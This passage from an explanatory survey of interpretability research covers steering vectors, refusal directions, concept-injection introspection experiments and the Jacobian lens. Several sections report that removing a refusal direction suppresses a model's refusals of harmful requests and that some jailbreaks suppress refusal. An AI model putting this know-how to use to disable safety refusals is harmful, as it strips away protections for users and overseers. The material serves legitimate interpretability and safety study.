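Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used this property to analyze layers from their weights alone in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). For any chosen output, the weights form a symmetric matrix that gives how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Its eigenvectors split the output into squared terms. The product x·g, for instance, equals ¼(x + g)² − ¼(x − g)², with one positive eigenvalue and one negative. Unlike the eigenvalues of a Jacobian, these eigenvalues describe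 the layer for every input.

In networks that classify handwritten digits, a few eigenvectors accounted for most of each output, and many looked like recognizable strokes. A small language model contained interactions that reverse the sentiment of a phrase such as "not good", the same kind of gating that a line attractor had failed to capture in recurrent networks. Analyzing a whole model this way is much harder. Each added layer can double the number of inputs multiplied together, so ten layers can produce products of 1,024 terms, and bilinear layers don't simplify the attention and normalization between them.

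## Steering vectors and the limits of a single direction, from 2023

Researchers also use linear directions to control a model, by adding a steering vector to its residual stream while it generates text. Turner and colleagues built some of the first steering vectors in 2023 by subtracting the activations for one text from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love". Even when a vector changes a behavior, researchers need separate evidence that the network itself uses that direction to produce the behavior.

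### Building a steering vector

Later work averages over many pairs of texts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used this procedure on Llama 2-7B-Chat:

1. Take a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows the target behavior. For short-sightedness, the question might offer $10 now or $100 in a week.
2. Run the model on the question followed by each answer, and record the residual stream after layer 13 at the answer token.
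3. Subtract one activation from the other, and average the differences over 250 questions to get the steering vector s.
4. While the model answers new questions, replace the activation a at that layer with a + αs, where α is the strength.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two groups' mean activations, so a strength of 1 moves one group's mean onto the other's. The method assumes linearity in that it applies the same shift to every prompt and expects it to suit them all. It does not linearize the network, which runs in full after the shift.

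### Changing a behavior and explaining it

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its activation extends far enough along a direction w. Any vector that points even slightly along w will then cause refusals if it is strong enough, even though refusal depends only on w. In Braun's experiments, seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that worked about equally well on average, although their cosine similarities were between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). These vectors can't all be the direction that the network uses, so successful steering is weak evidence that a vector is that direction.

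Removing a direction is a better test. For a direction r of length 1, the researcher replaces the activation a with a − (a·r)r, which leaves nothing along r. If the behavior disappears, the network probably needed something that r contains. In the best-known example, recounted in *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. This is good evidence that the models use something along that direction, but r could still mix the direction the network reads with others that it doesn't.

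### Several refusal directions

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a refusal direction from each of eleven sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, and others contained questions with missing information or requests for things the model can't do. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly at right angles.

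At the strengths reported, adding almost any of the eleven directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to short statements of confusion. Part of the similarity in refusal rates is a ceiling effect, since the rates can't differ much once a model refuses nearly every prompt. One exception was the direction from incomplete requests, which left Qwen-7B-Chat refusing about half of the prompts, as it did without steering.

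Removing the directions gave a different picture. The table shows how many of the harmful prompts that each model had refused it stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eleven | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| One direction calculated from all eleven sets together | 87% | 70% | 81% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the types of refusal share a core but also have separate components. A simple linear model would produce the same pattern. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and a separate part, with all the parts equally long and at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding one direction strongly enough supplies as much of the common part as refusal needs. Removing one takes away only half of the common part, and no strength setting can make up for that. Averaging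 all eleven directions shrinks the separate parts, so removing the average takes away 92% of the common part. The models could therefore rely largely on one direction that no single set of prompts identifies well.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains every positively weighted combination of its basis directions. Adding vectors can't show that these directions are separate mechanisms, because many directions at right angles to one another can all point partly along one shared direction. Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for separate mechanisms. According to *Minionese*, they found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) suppress refusal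 while the model still represents the request as harmful. These findings don't require refusal to lie on a curved surface, because several directions, or a cone of them, are consistent with linear storage.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early demonstrations reported average effects, which hid large differences between prompts. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat in 2024 and found that on many prompts it shifted the model's behavior in the wrong direction. The same behaviors tended to be hard to steer in both models. Part of the variation came from the models' bias toward particular answer tokens, such as A over B.

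Braun looked for the cause using 36 of the same multiple-choice datasets, each about a trait such as willingness to manipulate people. On 500 new questions per dataset, Braun measured how much steering raised the score of the answer that matches the trait, relative to the other answer. Steering lowered this relative score on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

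Two properties of the training activations predicted success. The first was the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences averaged to produce it. The second was the distance between the two groups' means along the vector, relative to the spread within each group. Individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the easiest datasets and more than four times as long in the hardest. If the differences within a dataset are all about the same length, the average cosines are about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively.

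*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviors (R² = 0.002). However, it measured separation as the size of the difference between the groups, without dividing by their spread, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Braun concludes that a constant shift is too simple for behaviors that the model represents nonlinearly. The evidence is indirect, because Braun compared only constant shifts and, as the thesis acknowledges, found only correlations. The differences can also agree poorly when the model represents the behavior linearly. Suppose each difference contains a behavior part of length 1 and an answer-letter part of length 4 that points one way when the matching answer is A and the opposite way when it is B. The letter parts cancel in the average and leave the behavior direction, although the average cosine between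 that direction and the individual differences is only 0.24.

The multiple-choice format shows that nonlinearity matters somewhere after layer 13. If all the later layers were linear, adding the steering vector s would change the score of A relative to B by the same amount on every question. Because A is the matching answer on half the questions, steering would help on that half and hurt on the other. In datasets where few questions move the wrong way, the later layers must therefore combine the shift with the content of the question. Since successful steering depends on this nonlinearity, nonlinearity alone can't explain the failures.

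### Linear accessibility

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed a way to predict whether steering will work without training a probe. The method uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. Its measure, linear accessibility, is the fraction of prompts for which the top word in this readout is the right answer.

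Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two answers, such as Europe and Asia. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. This correlation is high partly because some concepts were near zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but 0.84 to 0.93 in three other models, with 9 to 14 concepts in each. For tasks that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18.

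The measure works because the computation near the output is close to linear, so steering mainly favors the words that score highly when the vector is multiplied by the output matrix. In Gemma-2-2B, the target word of the vector for continents ranked third, and steering raised its probability by 0.20. The target word of the vector for odd and even numbers ranked below 13,000th, and steering had almost no effect, although the concept's accessibility was a moderate 0.27.

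Earlier in the network, a nonlinear probe could often find an answer that the logit lens missed. For arithmetic at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the probe was right 88% of the time, while the logit lens was never right. At the middle layer, steering raised the target word's probability by at most 0.006 in each of five tasks. Billa infers that the model holds these answers in a nonlinear form until later layers convert them.

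That inference is doubtful, because Billa trained the nonlinear probe but not the logit lens. A trained linear correction raised the lens's accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70%, so part of the gap comes from the lack of training. The nonlinear probe may also work out answers itself. At layer 1, it could already continue most sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", but it may only have learned which day follows Wednesday. An ordinary linear probe also scored above 93% at every layer, but this is weak evidence for linear storage, because only 10 of the 433 prompts in the sequence task had the target answer, and a probe that always predicted no would have scored 98%.

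The measure also applies to steering toward a particular word, but may not apply to general behaviors. The logit lens usually yields nothing readable in the first 70% to 80% of a model's layers, yet Braun's vectors worked at layer 13 of 32, and Billa could steer refusal in a small Llama model from the middle layer onward.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why one steering vector works on some prompts but not on others. It keeps the linear representation hypothesis but accounts for overlap between the directions of different concepts.

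For each prompt, they define an axis as the difference between the prompt's activations with and without an added instruction to express the concept. A steering vector has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. In their account, the part along the axis moves the output toward the concept, while the perpendicular part helps or hinders depending on its direction. They call the helpful directions sensitive sectors and prove that the axis and the steering vector don't determine where these sectors lie.

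To look for the sectors, they varied the steering vector around the axis in Gemma-2B-IT and measured the loss on a target sentence. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis but only 0.51 around it. With random directions instead of the fitted ones, it varied by 1.59 along the axis and 0.07 around it. The sectors are therefore more than noise, but their effect on the loss is about a twelfth of the axis's.

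A linear model also has sectors. If the loss changes linearly with the activation, moving in a circle around the axis makes the loss rise and fall as a cosine, with a fixed good side and bad side. The sector formula in Gao and colleagues' own proof reduces to a single cosine.

The other tests don't clearly favor the cylinder either. Shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis delayed both the concept's appearance and the garbled text. A linear account predicts the first delay if that part contains some of the concept's direction, and the shorter vector could explain the second. As the cylinder hypothesis predicts, prompts with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034), but any cause of variation unrelated to the axis would give the same result.

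The hypothesis also doesn't explain how a vector's effect can differ between prompts. In a linear network, adding a vector changes the scores by the same amount whatever the activation. Prompts could still need different strengths because they start at different distances from the point where the output changes, but the helpful directions would be the same for all of them. For those directions to vary, later layers have to respond differently to different prompts. In one case, outputs from the unhelpful side expressed the concept at moderate strength and lost it at higher strength, a reversal that can't happen if the score changes linearly with strength.

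### From too weak to too strong

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with steering strength. Typically, weak steering does little, moderate steering works, and strong steering produces nonsense. In Gao and colleagues' tests on two models, the share of outputs expressing the concept rose and then fell, while the share of garbled outputs kept rising. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the same effects of weak and strong steering in Qwen3.5-27B, but cautions that they don't establish a phase transition.

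The useful range of steering strengths differs between vectors. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) therefore uses, for each model and behavior, the largest strength in the range where performance is still rising. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) finds each vector's most responsive range and rescales that range to run from −1 to 1.

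Saturation and normalization could produce much of this curve. Suppose steering at strength α changes the score of a wanted word, relative to its only rival, from −6 to −6 + 2α. Separately, suppose the steering vector at strength 1 is perpendicular to the original activation and equally long, and that normalization rescales their sum to length 1.

| Strength | Probability of the wanted word | Original activation after normalization | Steering vector after normalization |
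|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The softmax is enough to explain the flat start, since the score rises steadily throughout. Normalization limits how much of the vector later layers receive and shrinks the original activation, which carries information about the prompt and the text so far. Losing that information could explain the breakdown, but this is a conjecture. Strong steering could also push later gates and attention scores outside their usual range.

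Another conjecture is that activation space contains stable regions where the output barely changes, so steering has little effect until it pushes the activation across a border. The curves alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A useful experiment would be to hold the normalization scales at their unsteered values, as Stolfo and colleagues did for confidence neurons, and see whether strong steering still produces nonsense.

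*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits and found that the effect of increasing the steering strength varied by trait. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate strengths made performance worse, and higher ones led to a new, stable pattern of behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user. Neither vector length nor the accuracy of the underlying probe predicted which of these effects a trait would show.

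The study concludes that coherence depends on a vector's direction as well as its size. One of its examples is weak evidence for this. The autonomy vector was still usable at a strength of 3 and the deference vector was not, but the deference vector is 2.7 times as long, so size alone could explain the difference. The new behavior at high strength is what one would expect from stable regions, but it appeared for only one trait in one model.

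### Recovery partway through an answer

A steered model can sometimes return to the question while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and boosted a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the subject at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

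Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in this way less than 1% of the time, and no model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they exclude any silent recovery. Recovery was most common slightly below the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Stronger steering led to repetitive text.

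The model doesn't need to sense the vector to restart its answer, because reading the off-topic text is enough. Sensing the vector is a separate ability, which researchers test by asking models about injected vectors. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model the beginnings of off-topic answers without steering, and found that steering makes restarts both less frequent and less likely to succeed. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases without steering, compared with 2% to 3% with it, and about 95% of the restarts succeeded without steering, compared with about 50% with it.

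The model's staying on topic after it corrects itself is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of continuations written under the same steering. The average was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might account for the rest, or the model might have some internal means of resisting the vector.

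To look for such a mechanism, they switched off 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. The share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features did not reduce successful recoveries. Some of the 26 were more active in off-topic text and others less, so the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

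## How a model notices an injected vector, from 2025

Some models can report that a researcher has added a vector to their activations, even before the vector has affected any of their text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) showed this in Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. Lindsey made a steering vector for a word such as "bread," told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and added the vector to the residual stream. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

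At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Steering toward bread makes a model talk about bread, so the model's ability to name the concept isn't surprising. Its initial "yes" is harder to explain, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection.

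### The simple linear explanation

Perhaps some concept vectors just happen to point toward "yes". Let b be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" without an injection. If the layers after the injection were linear, adding a vector v would give

score = b + w·v,

where w is the direction that favors "yes". The model would then report a thought whenever w·v was large enough to outweigh the negative b.

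Lindsey tested for a general bias toward "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Negated concept vectors also worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. The linear explanation could still account for this if some concept vectors point toward "yes" and others away from it, so that different concepts succeed when the vectors are negated.

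The linear explanation may be enough for yes-or-no answers in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In Llama-3.1-8B, a general shift toward "yes" accounted for the whole effect of the injection.

### Swapping one direction

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the linear explanation in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, usually with 100 trials each. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It gave no false positives in trials without an injection.

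They divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They took the direction between the two groups' mean vectors and split each concept vector into its projection on that direction and the remainder. If this direction alone determined detection, swapping projections between the groups would swap their detection rates, and swapping remainders would have no effect.

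| Vector injected | Easily detected concepts | Rarely detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Projection from the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Everything else from the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Both parts matter, and by similar amounts. The mean-difference direction therefore carries much of the signal but not all of it.

The swap result could still come from a single direction other than the mean-difference direction. Suppose the model's answer depends only on a direction halfway between the mean-difference direction and another at right angles to it. The vector's projection on the mean-difference direction and the rest of the vector then each supply half of the signal, so swapping either one changes the detection rate, although the mechanism is linear. Macar and colleagues repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection in a regression.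 Swapping the projection on that direction lowered detection from 65.3% to 49.6%, and swapping the rest of the vector lowered it to 31.6%. This makes a single direction less plausible, but the regression may have missed the right one.

They also measured how much of the variation in detection rates between concepts they could predict:

| Predictor | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Projection on the mean-difference direction | 0.309 |
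| The whole concept vector | 0.444 |
| 4,500 features in the layers after the injection | 0.624 |

The second predictor also uses a single direction, because a linear regression on the whole vector computes one weighted sum. The improvement from 0.309 to 0.444 therefore shows only that the mean difference was not the best direction. The rise to 0.624 fits a nonlinear mechanism, but later features should predict the answer better anyway because they are closer to it. A straight line would also fit imperfectly even if one direction fully determined detection, because detection followed an S-shaped curve when Macar and colleagues moved a synthetic vector from the mean of the rarely detected group toward the other mean and beyond.

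### Opposite vectors that both work

Testing opposite vectors gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on finding the right direction. In a linear account, injecting v gives a score of b + w·v and injecting −v gives b − w·v, where b is the score without an injection. If one vector raises the score, the other must lower it by the same amount. Gemma never reported a thought without an injection, so the linear account predicts that at most one of the two vectors can make it report one.

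For each pair of concepts A and B, Macar and colleagues injected A − B and then B − A. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of rarely detected ones. No linear readout can produce this result, even if it combines many directions, because any weighted sum of directions is a single direction.

A network that responded to the size of one projection and ignored its sign would also pass this test, so the test alone doesn't show that several directions are involved. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the mean-difference direction from the easily detected concepts and found the three directions along which the remainder varied most. One of these ran from casual to formal language. Steering either way along each of the three triggered detection.

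Normalization could contribute to this symmetry, since a large vector of either sign shrinks whatever else in the activation favors "no". But if that were the whole explanation, any vector of the same size should work. Lindsey found that concept vectors worked at strengths of 2 to 4. Random vectors had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8 to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100. In Gemma, longer concept vectors were slightly less likely to be detected (correlation −0.15).

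### From a disturbance to a "yes"

To find the mechanism, Macar and colleagues examined transcoder features in the MLP layers. They propose that detection happens in three steps:

1. The injected vector activates many evidence features, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds more strongly as the activation moves further in its preferred direction.
2. The evidence features suppress gate features in layers 45 to 61. Without an injection, the gate features are active and favor "no".
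3. With the gate features suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

These gate features add to the score for "no". Unlike the gates in LSTMs and attention, they don't multiply another signal. The nonlinearity comes from features that respond on only one side of zero.

A small example shows how opposite vectors can have the same effect. Suppose the steering strength is s and two evidence features are ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). The gate feature is 3 minus their sum, or zero if that is negative, and the score of "yes" over "no" is 1 minus the gate feature.

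| Strength s | Evidence features | Gate feature | "Yes" minus "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gate feature follows an inverted V that peaks where there is no steering. A linearization at s = 1 has a slope of 1. At s = −4 it predicts a score of −6, a firm "no", but the true score is 1 and the model answers "yes".

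The most important gate feature in Gemma, in layer 45, is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no". Its activity falls as the steering strength moves away from zero in either direction. Macar and colleagues found such features by using direct logit attribution, a linear tool, to select the 200 that contributed most to "no" over "yes". They then tested these features with finite interventions on the real network, using the transcoders only to calculate what to change.

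| Intervention | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Return the layer-45 MLP output to its unsteered average | 39.0% → 24.2% |
| Return the gate features to their unsteered values | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| Copy the steered gate values into an unsteered run | up to 25.1% |
| Return 441,000 evidence features to their unsteered values | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Copy the steered evidence values into an unsteered run | about 10.5% |
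| Return the 200 features that most favor "yes" to their unsteered values | no meaningful change |

The last row is further evidence against the simple linear explanation that the injection works by activating features that favor "yes". Most detections appear to require suppressing the gate features, but suppressing them alone reproduces only part of the effect.

An experiment also supports the connection between the first two steps. When the researchers returned the evidence features to their unsteered values while still injecting the concept, the main gate feature's activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, for the six concepts they tested, including one that the model never detected. But the evidence features are a much less specific finding than the gate features, because undoing the changes in 441,000 features reverses much of the injection's effect on the network.

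The circuit also explains little about which concepts the model detects. The main gate feature's activity correlates with detection at only −0.23, and steering suppresses the feature even for concepts the model misses. Macar and colleagues suggest that these concepts don't suppress it enough.

They also mapped how features transmit the effect of steering, using a version of integrated gradients that integrates from zero to the steering strength used. For "bread", this method identified the same gate feature in layer 45.

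### Where the default "no" comes from

Gemma's base model, which has no assistant training, claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and no more often on trials with one. The inverted V was also much weaker. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and training on the preferred answers alone did not produce it.

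Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower steering strength, and raised false claims from zero to 7.3%. The main gate feature kept its inverted V, so the gate is not simply the refusal mechanism.

Macar and colleagues also trained one constant vector that, when added at layer 29, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false claims. A linear addition can thus make a nonlinear detector more sensitive. But the vector did not improve self-knowledge in general. It made Gemma worse at recognizing text that someone else had written into its replies, with its success rate falling from 36.3% to 16.1%.

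Other models also show signs of a late preference for "no". According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised a model's probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%, but the logit lens showed a clearer signal in the middle layers.

### Detecting a thought without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that a model names the right concept only because continued steering makes it talk about that concept.

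Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. This suggests that the models fall back on a default word. It is weaker evidence that wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concept, because the grading instructions counted related words as correct, which left mainly unrelated words among the wrong guesses.

Three other experiments separate detection from naming:

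- **Priming.** Putting the concept word in the model's earlier reply raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4.
- **Stopping the steering before the answer.** Detection in Qwen barely changed, but for injections in the later layers, the model mentioned the concept much less often.
- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words for the earliest injection layer tested and 43 for the latest.

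Their controls also revealed a bias toward "yes" that Lindsey's unrelated questions had not shown. Plain factual questions rarely produced a false "yes". But when the researchers kept the wording of the injection prompt and asked whether the model could feel that it had hands, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time at one layer and injection strength. It answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate at which it reported thoughts injected into itself. But at many other layers, a steered model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

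Lederman and Mahowald originally took the gap between those two questions, where there was one, as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered detection. A short prompt about another model still often produced fewer reports than the original question, but the results depended heavily on wording.

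### Where the accounts conflict

Gemma's detection rate depends strongly on the concept, but this is compatible with a content-agnostic account. A detector can respond more to some concepts than others without its output identifying the concept that triggered it. The proposed circuit would work this way, because different evidence features suppress the same gate features.

The disagreement is about how the model names the concept. Some of the evidence features are specific to a topic, such as geology for "granite". When Macar and colleagues began Gemma's answer with a claim of detection, returning the evidence features to their unsteered values lowered correct naming from 57.7% to 38.3%. Information about the concept therefore passes through features that also help with detection. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that steering makes the word more likely and these features merely transmit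 that effect. The experiment doesn't rule this out.

The accounts also differ on how much bias toward "yes" remains. Macar and colleagues consider their findings hard to reconcile with a general bias, but none of their seven prompts includes a question about hands, cows or another model. A circuit that weakens a default "no" could easily produce false "yes" answers to such questions. Recording the gate features while Gemma answers these questions would show whether the same circuit causes the false answers.

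In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they injected no vector but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Gemma 3 27B could mostly tell injections from ordinary trials, but it failed when it also had to tell them from altered prompts. These results are consistent with a circuit that responds to unusual activations whatever their cause.

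A test with no "yes" option avoids much of the dispute about bias. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a vector at one of ten tokens and asked the model which one it was, with "none" as another option. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. With random vectors of the same size, they scored below 10%. Injection must therefore do more in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models, than cause a general shift toward "yes", although that model also named a token on 37% of trials without an injection.

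Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads in the middle layers of each model that influence whether it reports a position, and one or two later heads that help select the position. They then copied the first group's outputs from a run with the injection at one token, and the second group's outputs from a run with the injection at another. The models named the second token on about 38% to 40% of trials and the first on 3% to 5%. Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered in Gemma. However, the tasks differ in that the ten-token test requires attention to carry information from the injected token to the answer, and Zou and colleagues did not study the MLP layers.

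They also compared concepts that the models located well with those located poorly. Injecting a well-located concept changed the keys in the first group of heads only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injecting a poorly located one, but the changes lined up with the heads' queries 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A concept's detectability may therefore depend more on whether later layers respond to its direction than on how much it disturbs the network.

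## The Jacobian lens and its correction, 2026

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, translates a model's activations into words using slopes averaged over many prompts. Researchers can use it instead of asking the model about its own activations, where the answer depends on the wording of the question and on any bias toward "yes". In August, a modified version called the R-lens gave clearer readouts in early layers by replacing some of those slopes.

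### From an activation to a list of words

The older logit lens, from 2020, applies the model's final normalization, output matrix W and softmax directly to the residual stream h at a middle layer. The highest-scoring tokens are read as a description of h. This assumes that middle layers already store a concept along the direction it will have at the output, which is reasonable in late layers, where little remains to be added to h, but less so in early ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the readouts are also biased toward certain tokens, and that the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

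The Jacobian lens puts a matrix in place of the layers that the logit lens skips. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define it for each layer as

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t),

where h(t) is the residual stream at token t in that layer, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The procedure is:

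1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like its training data.
2. For each prompt, compute the Jacobians from every token t to every token t′ at or after it.
3. Average them over tokens and prompts, which leaves one matrix J per layer.
4. To read an activation h, compute softmax(W·norm(J·h)) and sort the vocabulary by score.

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. Each row of W·J is the lens vector of one token, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that token at the current position or a later one.

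When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked a question that required working out that a planet was Mars, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but produced only fragments in the earlier layers.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Since the lens is built from effects on the output, a match between its readout and the model's next output is weak evidence. A better test uses concepts that the model relies on but that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained and swapped the two amounts at every token, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

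Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer, so overlap between the "spider" vector and the vector for "8" is probably not the only reason the swap works.

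The next test started from directions found without the lens. For each hidden concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. Part of this gap is due to the method, because lens vectors are defined as directions that affect the output. In a more informative control, the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the activation's lens components at their original values. The success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the lens directions in later layers.

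A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. In 192 trials with four kinds of concept, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept had been weak in the readout.

The lens vectors controlled only some of the model's behavior. When the "Spanish" lens vector was swapped for the "French" one on a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification.

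All of these are finite interventions, and their results come from running the full nonlinear network. The slopes only set the directions, so the results don't depend on the slopes being accurate for large changes.

### Variants and stated limits

Gurnee and colleagues varied how they computed the Jacobian lens on Sonnet 4.5. They used medians instead of means, changed which later tokens counted, and measured effects at the last layer instead of the second-to-last, their default layer for this model. With as few as 10 prompts, the Jacobian lens still beat the logit lens at revealing intermediate concepts.

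One variant of the lens blocked the gradient through attention's queries and keys, so a change in h could alter the information attention moves but not the attention weights. The readouts stayed much the same, and removing the resulting directions sometimes had a larger effect on the output. Shifts in attention therefore contribute little to the lens, but they may still matter to the model. When a token receives almost no attention, its weight barely responds to small changes in its score, so even an ordinary Jacobian would miss a head that a larger change would redirect.

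Most of the lens's stated limits are unrelated to linearity. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense. The combinations of lens vectors used to describe an activation never account for more than 10% of its variance.

In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise, and the paper leaves open whether linearization is the reason. Either those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian fails to read what they hold because the final layer is so far away.

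### What the average hides

If a gate is open in half of all contexts and shut in the rest, its average slope is one half, although its actual slope is one when open and zero when shut. A lens built from the average gives the signal a weight of one half in every context.

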